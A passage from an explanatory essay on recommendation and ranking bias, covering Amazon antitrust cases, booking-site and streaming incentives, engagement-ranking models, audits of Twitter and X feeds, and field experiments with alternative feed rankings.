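Judge John Chun allowed the FTC's case to proceed in 2024 but dismissed a few claims by states that had joined it (Fortune, 2024). The trial, which Chun will decide without a jury, was then due in October 2026. He later moved it to March 29, 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025). The two sides have since argued over whether to keep that date, because a California judge called the January start of another Amazon trial unrealistic (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). As of November 30, 2026,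 the March date still stood and both sides had filed their final pretrial answers (Rhodes, *Price Fixing*, 2026).

In a separate suit filed in 2026, the FTC and 22 states allege that Amazon overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion by manipulating how it set advertising prices, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. The direct victims would be advertisers, although sellers may pass some of their advertising costs on to shoppers.

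### Hotels that are cheaper elsewhere

A booking site typically earns a commission only if the traveller books through it. Suppose a hotel charges 100 on one site, which keeps 15, and 90 on a rival site. Some travellers will find the hotel on the first site and book it on the second, so the first site earns nothing from them. It therefore has a reason to recommend hotels that cost the same everywhere.

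Booking sites seem to act on this incentive. Garcia Pires and colleagues report that Hunold and colleagues (2020) found that the sites rank hotels lower when their prices are lower on competing sites. This makes hotels less willing to list on several sites.

The site may be punishing hotels that offer lower prices elsewhere, but an algorithm that simply ranks hotels by how often visitors book them would produce the same pattern, because those hotels lose some of their bookings to the other site. The distinction matters to a regulator trying to prove intent, but less to travellers, who in both cases get a list that reflects the site's chance of earning a commission and hides some of the hotels they could book most cheaply.

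### Why a subscription service might bias its list

Besides steering subscribers to cheaper material, a music or video service can use its recommendations to lower what it pays for content.

*Not as Good as It Used to Be* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2024) models a music service that pays two labels a royalty each time someone plays their songs. The service has no reason to favour either label if their music is equally good, but if one label's music is better, that label can charge more, and the service steers listeners towards the cheaper one. This saves royalties directly and also reduces demand for the better music, so the better label can't charge as much.

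The service can bias its recommendations only so far, because listeners can leave, and so can the better label, without which nobody in the model would subscribe. Listeners who like a mixture of both labels get the most biased lists, because they benefit most from the service and will put up with more bias. Those who strongly prefer one label could buy its albums instead, so the service gives them something closer to what they want. The long-run effect may be worse than poor recommendations, because if nothing limited the bias, neither label would have any reason to make its music better than the other's.

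Some evidence fits this prediction. Artists and labels using Spotify's Discovery Mode pay a commission on a song's streams in certain parts of the service in return for promotion there, which makes the song cheaper for Spotify to play. Gambato and Sandrini also describe a study by Freimane, which found that Google News replaced some articles from larger publishers with cheaper alternatives after a legal change strengthened publishers' bargaining position. This is fairly good evidence that cost influenced the selection, because the law changed the publishers' bargaining power, not the quality of their journalism.

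Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021) found that Spotify's own playlists favour music from independent labels, according to *Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Drugov and Jeon, 2026). This is hard to interpret, because Spotify might want to save money or weaken the major labels before the next negotiation, or its editors might like to promote lesser-known artists.

Netflix pays a fixed fee for the films and series it licenses, so an extra viewing costs it nothing and royalties can't explain bias in its recommendations. Drugov and Jeon show that such a service can still gain from bias if it will have to negotiate again.

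The model has two periods and two shows, one made by the platform and one by an outside studio. Only the platform knows which show suits a viewer better. If there were only one period, the platform would do best by recommending honestly, because viewers would pay more for a service that matched them well.

When the model includes a second period, today's recommendations also shape what viewers expect to enjoy later. A viewer who is recommended the platform's own show concludes that this kind of show suits them. The more viewers believe this, the better the platform could manage without the studio, and the less it has to pay the studio in the next negotiation. This effect always favours recommending the platform's own show.

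The other effect pushes the platform to recommend whichever show is better on average. Viewers who think the better show suits them expect more from next year's service and will pay more for it. If the studio's show is better on average, the platform has a reason to recommend it even to some people who would prefer the platform's own.

The balance depends on the platform's bargaining power, meaning the share it keeps of the gain from a deal with the studio. Suppose the platform's show is the better match for 40% of viewers. Drugov and Jeon's formulas then give:

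| Platform's bargaining power | Viewers who get a recommendation for its own show |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 56% |
| 0.83 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 1.00 | 28% |

A platform with strong bargaining power gains little from a better fallback, so it cares more about how much viewers expect from the full catalogue. A platform whose bargaining power is below about 0.63 recommends its own show so often that viewers ignore the recommendation and watch the studio's show.

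The platform doesn't gain from this overall. Viewers expect the bias and pay less in the first period, which hurts both the platform and the studio. The platform would earn more if it could promise to recommend honestly, but viewers can't check whether it does.

The model assumes that the platform can charge viewers different prices based on what it recommended to them in the past, which is a strong assumption for a service with standard plans. I also don't know of a good test of the model. Drugov and Jeon note that Netflix is known for promoting its own productions, but it could be doing so because subscribers can't watch them anywhere else.

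### When the platform and the user want the same list

A ranking that favours the platform in some ways can still be useful. The Amazon experiment hid some products to move others up the page, which let Farronato and colleagues separate the effect of a product's visibility from the quality of the products Amazon had ranked highly. About half of the link between a product's position and its appeal to shoppers reflected quality that the price, ratings and other visible features didn't capture.

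Waldfogel's data also suggest that Amazon rewards both low prices and high ratings, contrary to the model by Li and colleagues. Cheaper products ranked higher on all but one of the 22 national sites, and better-rated products ranked higher too. Amazon may earn more when people find something they want to buy.

Personalised rankings provide more direct evidence that platforms and users can share interests. Donnelly and colleagues compared them, in a large field experiment, with a list that showed everyone the bestsellers first. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, summarise the result as a substantial but uneven gain in consumer surplus. Garcia Pires and colleagues add that some personalisation also benefited the platform and sellers.

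This is good evidence that shoppers can benefit from a commercial recommendation algorithm, but not that the algorithm is unbiased. A bestseller list ignores individual taste, so a personalised list could sacrifice some accuracy for profit and still suit shoppers much better. Measuring the bias would require comparing the platform's list with the best personalised list it could have produced for shoppers.

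Higher prices may also offset part of what users gain from personalisation. Garcia Pires and colleagues cite work by Kaye (2024) on travel sites, where personalisation helped people discover less popular hotels but let hotels charge more.

In *The paradox of platform recommendations* (2025), Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay model a related conflict over whether a platform should recommend a competing product at all. In their model, the platform takes a percentage of sales, two sellers offer the same product, and some buyers would see only one seller without a recommendation.

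Suppose a product costs nothing to supply, as with software, and 100 potential buyers value it at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 100. These numbers are invented and leave out the cost of making recommendations. If each buyer sees only one seller, the price is 50 and total revenue is 2,500. If the platform shows everyone both sellers, competition lowers the price to 33 and revenue falls to about 2,220. Buyers' surplus rises from 1,250 to about 2,220, but the platform, which takes a percentage of revenue, earns less and would rather not recommend both sellers.

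The conflict disappears if the product is expensive to supply. At a cost of 50 per sale, including an allowance for the platform's fee, the recommendation lowers the price only from 75 to 67. Enough extra people buy to raise sales revenue from 1,875 to about 2,220, so both the platform and the buyers gain. In this example, their interests align whenever the cost is above about 14.

In the model, a recommendation can also reassure buyers, who learn more about a product by reading about a similar one. Reassured buyers will pay more, so the price rises. Garcia Pires and colleagues find that in young, niche markets this effect can outweigh the extra competition, so that recommendations hurt buyers while the platform profits from them, at least when costs are low. But the two sellers' products are identical in the model, so it leaves out the chance that a buyer will find something more suitable.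 Finding a better match is probably the main benefit of recommendations in a niche market, and Donnelly and colleagues' experiment suggests that this benefit can be large.

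## Does ranking by engagement show people what they want?

A social feed doesn't sell its users anything, so the company that runs it can't learn what they want from their purchases, as a shop can. It has to infer this from smaller actions, and most companies use engagement. For example, in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including whether the user would stay on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

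Platforms rank by engagement largely because it is convenient. Every visit produces engagement data within seconds and at no extra cost, whereas few users fill in a survey or press a "do not recommend" button. The researcher Ziv Epstein says in Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, "Engagement is easy to measure, so the platforms use it." Engagement also brings in money, because people who keep scrolling see more advertisements. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a list of the newest tweets.

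Most people have at some point regretted how long they spent on their phone, so more time spent on Twitter can be good for the company without being good for users.

### Two selves and one feed

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan consider a platform that only wants to make its users happy, but judges their happiness by how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

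Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a deliberating self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically continues to the next one. The deliberating self decides whether to start a visit, but can end it only when the latest item hasn't appealed to the impulsive self. The researchers treat the deliberating self's preferences as what the user really wants, which is close to considered judgement.

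Four numbers determine how a visit goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the deliberating self is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could have got from spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the deliberating self wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item grips the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

At first the user is happy to be there. This part of the visit lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each one leaves the user better off by *v* − *W*. Then the deliberating self has had enough, but the user stays until an item fails to grip. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs the user *W* and gives nothing back. The expected length of a visit, *T*, and its expected value to the user, *S*, are therefore

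$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If *S* would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

Suppose the feed consists of one-minute videos, with *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, and the platform can choose how moreish the videos are. (These numbers are invented.)

| Moreishness *p* | Minutes the user wanted | Extra minutes | Total watch time | Value to the user |
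|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | – | – | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

The platform sees only watch time. As it makes the videos more moreish, watch time nearly triples, which seems to confirm that users like the change, but the value of a visit falls from 20 to 1. Watch time peaks at 30 minutes, when *p* is about 0.952 and a visit is worth nothing to the user. If the videos become any more moreish, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing the platform can vary, the feed with the longest visits leaves the user no better off than staying away.

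Here a well-meaning platform pushes a typical user to the point of leaving because it has misread the data. The monopolist in Hagiu and Jullien's model did the same to its most distant visitor, but it did so knowingly, to make money.

Moreish content isn't always bad for people. Suppose moreish videos are also more enjoyable, so that *v* is 3 + *p*. The user now does best when *p* is about 0.68, where a visit lasts 12 minutes and is worth 24.7, compared with 20 if nothing were moreish. Up to that point, watch time and the user's happiness rise together. But watch time keeps rising until *p* is about 0.97, when the user watches for 40 minutes and again gains nothing.

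Engagement can also mislead when users have no impulsive self. Someone who wants to fix a dripping tap might find one feed with short, clear videos (*v* = 3, *q* = 0.8), which take 5 minutes and are worth 10 to them, and another with padded videos (*v* = 1.5, *q* = 0.9), which take 10 minutes and are worth 5. The padded videos get more watch time because they take longer to explain the repair.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement can go wrong in only two ways in their model. If the most engaging feed is worse for the user than another available feed, then compared with the best feed, it either is more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer with less valuable items. When none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, ranking by engagement works nearly as well as ranking by value.

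The model probably understates how bad real feeds can be for users. It assumes that users can estimate how much they will get out of a visit on average, so they never keep returning to a feed that makes them worse off overall. People who underestimate their own impulsiveness might keep returning to such a feed.

### Mistake or commercial choice?

The platform in this model isn't trying to exploit anyone. If real feeds suit their users poorly for the same reason, the cause is a prediction error rather than recommendation bias, and blaming the profit motive would be wrong or at least premature.

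The feed alone can't show whether a platform is trying to serve its users. In the example, a platform that cared only about selling advertisements, and earned the same from every minute watched, would pick exactly the same videos as one that wanted its users to be happy. Better evidence would be how a company acts when it has a chance to find out what its users want.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out. A platform could ask users how long they had meant to stay and compare that with how long they did. In the third row of the table, those figures are 10 and 19 minutes. The platform could also survey people after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then starts to fall, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. Finally, it could check whether fewer people visit as visits get longer. The platform wouldn't need many survey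 answers, because it would use them to decide how far to trust engagement rather than to rank individual posts.

If a company runs such checks, sees that its ranking hurts users and keeps it for the revenue, it has made a commercial choice. It is harder to say whether a company that never checks has done the same, since not knowing can also be profitable.

X's ragebait is a mixed case. The company changed the reply weight, as one would expect if it were correcting an error, but it already knew about the problem, so by then the ragebait was no longer an innocent mistake. It isn't clear how long X had known, or whether it acted for its users' sake or because ragebait had started to drive away users or advertisers.

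### Twitter's ranking against the newest tweets

Milli and colleagues directly tested whether people want what an engagement ranking gives them. They collected their data between February 11 and 27, 2023, a few months before Twitter became X, and published the results in PNAS Nexus in 2025.

The researchers recruited 806 American adults through an online survey platform, all of whom said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension hid each person's Twitter page while it recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made the reader feel, and whether it was political. If it was, they asked which way it leaned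 and whether it was hostile to the other side. They also asked whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

The results below show how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers varied among the newest tweets. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
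| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

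Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they liked its political choices less than the newest political tweets, so it presumably did better on other subjects. Users said they wanted its selection only 0.06 standard deviations more than a feed that simply showed the latest tweets from accounts they followed. That is a small advantage for software that had a great deal of data on each user's past behaviour.

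Readers felt more of every emotion in the survey, including sadness and anxiety, when the algorithm ranked their posts. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring people back. The increase in every emotion fits a ranking that rewards strong reactions of any kind.

Because both lists came from the same person at the same time, the differences can't be due to some people choosing to follow angrier accounts. Milli and colleagues also got similar results when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets' content in place of the participants. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the algorithm amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

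But the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall. The audit also excluded advertisements, so its results don't cover the part of the feed where Twitter's financial interest was most direct.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to simulate a different feed. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want it, then kept the top ten.

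Tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in Twitter's feed, and more happiness. The feed was also less partisan, nearly all because it removed tweets by the reader's opponents, and contained less political hostility, nearly all because it removed attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. The new feed also didn't significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with Twitter's.

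So asking people what they want may give them a more pleasant feed that agrees with them more. The extra agreement may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. The algorithm had picked about half of the twenty tweets to maximise engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, the feed contained much less hostility and no longer showed readers more from their own side. This is encouraging because users had rated the swapped tweets equally, so the change didn't give them tweets they said they wanted less.

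The tendency may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less.

### X's feed and its users' values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, August 2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared X's feed with users' values, which are broader than their opinions of particular posts. They studied 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party.

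Each participant took a standard psychological survey of how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security, tolerance and protecting nature. A browser extension collected posts from the "Following" feed, which contains only accounts the user has chosen, and from the "For You" feed. An AI model classified each post by the values it expressed. The researchers then compared the two feeds to determine which values the algorithm promoted for each person.

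People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but on average, the more a user cared about a value, the less the algorithm promoted posts expressing it. The algorithm favoured posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

To find out why, the researchers recorded what participants did on X over the next 24 hours. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the posts people liked or reposted generally matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and those that Democrats replied to slightly conflicted with their values on average. Most engagement was with posts that matched users' values, and the conflict came from replies, so Stanford's summary of the study is misleading when it says that users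 are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, according to 404 Media, but a small share can matter a great deal when the weights are unequal. X's August 2026 weights give a reply ten times as many points as a like. If the other 93.2% of interactions had all been likes, and the algorithm had predicted everything correctly, replies would have supplied about 42% of the points. (The weights in 2024 may have been different.)

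The researchers suggest that the cause is the feedback loop behind ragebait, in which arguing with posts brings more of them. The loop would be stronger for Democrats because they object more to the posts they reply to. In an article reprinted by Stuff, the researchers say the promoted content was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. The mismatch for Democrats could still be small, because this figure is only a ratio.

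The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that replies cause the mismatch. Another possibility is that X promotes whatever is popular. The researchers found that posts with high engagement across the platform tended to be closer to Republican values, so promoting them to everybody would produce a larger mismatch for Democrats, even if the algorithm ignored each person's replies. But this wouldn't easily explain why Republicans also got posts that conflicted with their values. Both mechanisms may contribute, and Epstein told 404 Media that more research would be needed to explain the party difference.

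A mismatch between people's values and their feeds is also weaker evidence of a bad feed than the answers in the Twitter audit. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted each kind of tweet, whereas Epstein and colleagues had to infer this from what people care about in general. Someone who cares deeply about nature may still want to read about crime in their city or what the other party is planning.

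Both teams studied feeds that X has since changed. The Twitter audit predates the company's renaming, and the PNAS data predate both the system whose code X released in January 2026 and the change to the reply weight that summer. The two audits covered different versions of the feed and used different measures, but their findings point in a similar direction, so the problem probably wasn't short-lived. It is not known whether the current feed still has it.

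### Are surveys more honest than clicks?

All of this evidence relies on what people say about themselves. A sceptic could argue that behaviour is a more accurate measure, because telling a researcher that you want fewer political fights sounds good and requires no sacrifice, whereas spending your evening on those fights means giving up something else. On this view, the algorithm's ranking reflects what people really like better than surveys do, because people tell surveys what they would like to be seen liking.

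Some research suggests that people seek out the extreme content that critics blame algorithms for promoting. Media Bias Detector's *examining media coverage of misinformation* cites work by Hosseinmardi and Watts which found that audience demand is the main reason people consume extreme content. Milli and colleagues similarly note that YouTube users often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links from other sites.

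People are also bad at listing everything they like. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the interests that 698 users of a news service declared in their profiles with the articles they clicked on. For 77% of them, the category they clicked on most was among their declared interests. But of all the categories on either a user's declared list or their most-clicked list, only about 23% were on both. A feed that relied on the profiles would include most people's main interest but miss much of the rest. The mismatch needn't mean that anyone was dishonest, since someone may enjoy an article about volcanoes without ever thinking to list volcanoes as an interest.

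The results on X and Twitter, however, are harder to dismiss as polite answers. In the Twitter audit, the feed built from participants' answers kept about as many attacks on the other side as Twitter's own feed did. If participants had been trying to look respectable, they should have rejected hostile tweets whoever the target was. They were apparently willing to say they wanted to see their opponents insulted.

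In the PNAS study, users' survey answers also agreed with most of their behaviour. They followed accounts that shared their values, and liked and reposted posts that did too. The conflict is therefore only partly between what users say and what they do, because their replies also conflict with their other behaviour. Following and reposting could also be forms of display, since they are public, but replies are just as public.

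Replies are also the hardest of these acts to interpret, because people reply both when they are delighted and when they are furious. An algorithm that gives every reply the same positive weight treats both the same. People can also only react to what a feed shows them, so someone who argues with a political post hasn't chosen it over an article about volcanoes that the algorithm left out.

A better test would let people choose between whole feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes experiments with 141 and 250 people who could set how much weight a feed gave to each value. They built feeds that reflected the values they wanted, and these feeds differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. So people's stated values are at least clear enough to rank by. The experiments don't establish that people would be more satisfied with these feeds after a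 month, or would keep using them.

Clicks and surveys probably agree well enough on ordinary posts that a platform loses little by using clicks. They often disagree on political posts on X, where the case for trusting surveys over replies is fairly strong. The case for trusting surveys over watch time is weaker, because neither audit tested how well the time people spend on individual posts matches what they say they want.

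### What creators learn to post

Engagement ranking also affects what people post, because they can see which of their posts do well, and many adjust. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Clementson (2026) describes engagement ranking as a selection environment that rewards some messages. In this account, people learn which messages spread, and so what is available to read gradually changes.

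This could make the audits misleading, because both used posts from followed accounts as the baseline. If the people who run those accounts have already learned to write for the algorithm, the baseline has changed too.

Suppose an algorithm is twice as likely to show a provocative post as a calm one. If a share *s* of all posts are provocative, they make up 2*s*/(1 + *s*) of the feed. With invented numbers, the feed might develop like this as creators adapt:

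| Stage | Provocative posts written | Provocative posts in the feed | Difference an audit would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before creators adapt | 20% | 33% | 13 points |
| Some have adapted | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| Most have adapted | 80% | 89% | 9 points |

The feed would be at its worst in the last stage, when provocative posts would make up 89% of it, compared with 20% if nobody had ever ranked by engagement. Yet an auditor would find the smallest difference at that stage and might conclude that the algorithm had become milder.

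The same problem affects experiments that give some users a different feed for weeks or months. Clementson notes that changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes, while Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that X's algorithm did shift some opinions. We can learn little from either result about how ranking affects the supply of posts, because participants who switch to a chronological feed still read posts by people who are writing for everyone else's ranked feeds.

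A similar difficulty is that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, as Milli and colleagues point out, so over the years even the "Following" feed comes to reflect the ranking. This weakens the earlier argument that following an account is a deliberate choice, but only somewhat, since users still choose which of those accounts to follow.

The size of the effect on supply is much less clear. Clementson's article presents an argument but no measurements, and the audits weren't designed to detect changes in supply. X checks for posts that fish for replies, probably because some creators write them, which hints that creators respond to the reward.

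Ranking may not be the main influence on what people post, either. Munger, who writes the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, argues that the largest effect on social media is the feedback producers get from their audience. If every feed were chronological, people would still get likes and replies, and they would still notice that their angriest post got the most. A ranking algorithm adds to this by showing posts with early reactions to more people, which brings more reactions. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to change the ranking for a whole community, including the people who post in it, and track their posts long enough to see habits change.

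## What does a platform lose if it ranks for its users instead?

Even a platform that knows its ranking serves users badly may keep it if changing it would cost too much. For a platform funded by advertising, revenue is roughly

$$\text{users} \times \text{time per user} \times \text{advertisements per minute} \times \text{price per advertisement}$$

A ranking that suits users better might reduce the time each one spends on the platform but keep more of them from leaving. It might also raise ad prices because people are more attentive. Companies can measure all of these effects but publish little about them, while outside researchers can usually measure only time or engagement, and only for a few months.

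### Switching the algorithm off

The simplest experiment replaces the ranked feed with a chronological one. Academics working with Meta did this for some Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election, and engagement fell. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) puts the drop in use from such drastic changes at 20 to 50%, although that range also includes people who left Facebook altogether.

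Losing even 20% of use would be very serious for a company that sells attention. But this is an estimate of what personalised ranking is worth to the platform, not of what the platform would lose by ranking for users, because a chronological feed doesn't try to find the posts someone would most like to see. The comparison group's feed was also unusual, because Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, as *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out.

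On X the loss seems to be smaller. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% were using the ranked feed. When the researchers moved some of these people to the chronological feed, an index of self-reported engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Moving people from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised it by 0.14. Of the people who made that switch, 82% said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch measurably changed people's wellbeing.

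Gauthier and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in political opinions, and suggest that it arises because people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm even after it is turned off. If the same is true of engagement, those accounts would keep a chronological feed interesting for a while, and a seven-week test would understate what X would lose over several years. However, the plausible sizes of the two engagement effects overlap, so the asymmetry in engagement may not be real. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and used X more often, and they may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

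### Keeping a ranking but changing its aim

A platform can rank posts by something other than engagement. William Brady and colleagues tested an alternative on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* summarises the experiment, which appeared in Nature in May 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, 2,000 American users each had one of three randomly assigned feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third, a "diversified" feed, showed more posts that were constructive and fewer that were toxic or came from people who post constantly.

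The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Yet it didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did.

At face value, the results show that Bluesky gained nothing from the engagement ranking. But the researchers built that ranking themselves, and a commercial algorithm with years of data behind it would probably hold people's attention better. Participants may also not have been free to use Bluesky less. The proposal that referees assessed in Nature's *Peer Review File* required them to log in at least twice a day and to post, like or share something at least once. One referee objected that people could like the first post they saw and leave. If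 the final study kept this rule, its results are decent evidence about enjoyment but weak evidence about what a platform would lose.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test different feed rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. They randomly assigned each person to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives, most of them designed to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. People could use their feeds as much or as little as they liked. Across all five alternatives, an index of that hostility fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is a small effect.

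The table shows the change in time on each platform as a percentage of average use, and the change in users' reported experience in standard deviations. Asterisks mark differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

| What the ranking did | Facebook | X | Reddit | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved constructive posts up | −6% | +5% | −11% | −0.025 |
| Moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down | −7%* | +16%* | −12%* | −0.016 |
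| Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −8%* | +12%* | −8% | −0.064* |
| Replaced political posts with ones both parties should value | +1% | −17%* | +1% | −0.010 |
| Added posts from reliable news outlets | −7%* | +6% | −2% | −0.068* |

The percentages look large partly because people spent so little time on these sites on their computers. The 16% gain on X is about half a minute a day.

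Stray and colleagues also report an average loss across all five rankings of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and an average gain of 0.32 on X. These figures are probably a mistake, because they are almost identical to the averages for the first two rankings alone. A simple average of the five separate results is a loss of 0.29 minutes a day on Facebook, a loss of 0.12 on Reddit and a gain of 0.13 on X.

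Four of the five rankings seem to have increased time on X, which is surprising because any change should have reduced it if X's own algorithm were already maximising time. One possible explanation is that X maximises a weighted sum of predicted reactions instead. The project's lead researcher says in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the team doesn't know the reason.

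Some of X's gain may have come from the other two sites, because the extension changed all three at once. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, time on Facebook barely fell. If the new ranking had simply made Facebook duller, they should have spent less time there too. This is consistent with people who used both sites moving some of their time from Facebook to X, although the people who hadn't used X may also have differed in other ways. A platform that changed its ranking alone could therefore do better or worse than the table suggests.

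The extension also couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Someone who liked the new X feed might have opened it on a computer instead of a phone, which would look like extra time even if their total time hadn't changed. The sample was also unusual because, of the roughly 17,000 people who installed the extension, only those who kept it for at least a week counted, and people who found the new feeds unbearable could uninstall it at any time.

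### More time, worse experience

These rankings were meant to improve relations between political opponents, so they aren't a direct test of ranking for users. On average, users reported a slightly worse experience (−0.038 standard deviations) when asked whether they had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world.

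The ranking that challenged stereotypes increased time on X by 12% and total likes, shares and other reactions across the three platforms by about 11%, but users reported a worse experience. A company that judged this ranking by engagement would have considered it a success.

The extension also put a question into people's feeds each week, such as whether reading the platform that day made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. None of the answers changed significantly. But few people responded, and the margins of error were much wider than the effects in the main surveys, so the rankings may still have changed how people felt.

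Unlike a company, the researchers didn't first refine their rankings by testing them on users. A platform that made a serious effort could probably find a ranking that reduced hostility without making the experience worse. Small changes might also have large effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a field experiment on a video platform in which altering at most one in 400 recommendations raised total use by about 2% and use at night by nearly 15% during the week of the change. The effect on engagement lasted for several weeks. On reflection, those users might not have chosen to watch more videos at night.

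### Why a test lasting weeks can mislead

Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year. Experiments typically last between three days and three months, but the companies care more about results over quarters or years, so they have to extrapolate. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop on this problem, attended by 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

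The experts agreed that a short test usually gets the direction right. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But they named changes to the quality or relevance of content as one of the main exceptions, and those are the changes that matter most here:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Higher than in the comparison group after a year |
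| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality signals, such as one against clickbait, for some users | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Less activity after two years |

In all three cases, the better-quality version got less use at first and more later, probably because people react immediately to what is on the screen but take longer to change how often they come back. Someone who gets fewer tempting notifications opens Facebook less that week, but takes months to learn that the notifications are now worth opening. Microsoft found the reverse when it deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant for an experiment. People initially worked harder to find what they wanted, then gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less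 often.

According to Sigerson and colleagues, when a social network changes its ranking, it can take about a month for even half of the eventual effect on the number of daily users to appear. Suppose a platform shows less clickbait, which immediately cuts the time people spend per visit by 1%. Visits eventually rise by 2%, and half of the remaining rise arrives every 30 days. These numbers are invented, apart from the month. After *d* days, the percentage change in total time is approximately

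$$-1 + 2\left(1 - 2^{-d/30}\right)$$

| Day | Change in total time |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.70% |
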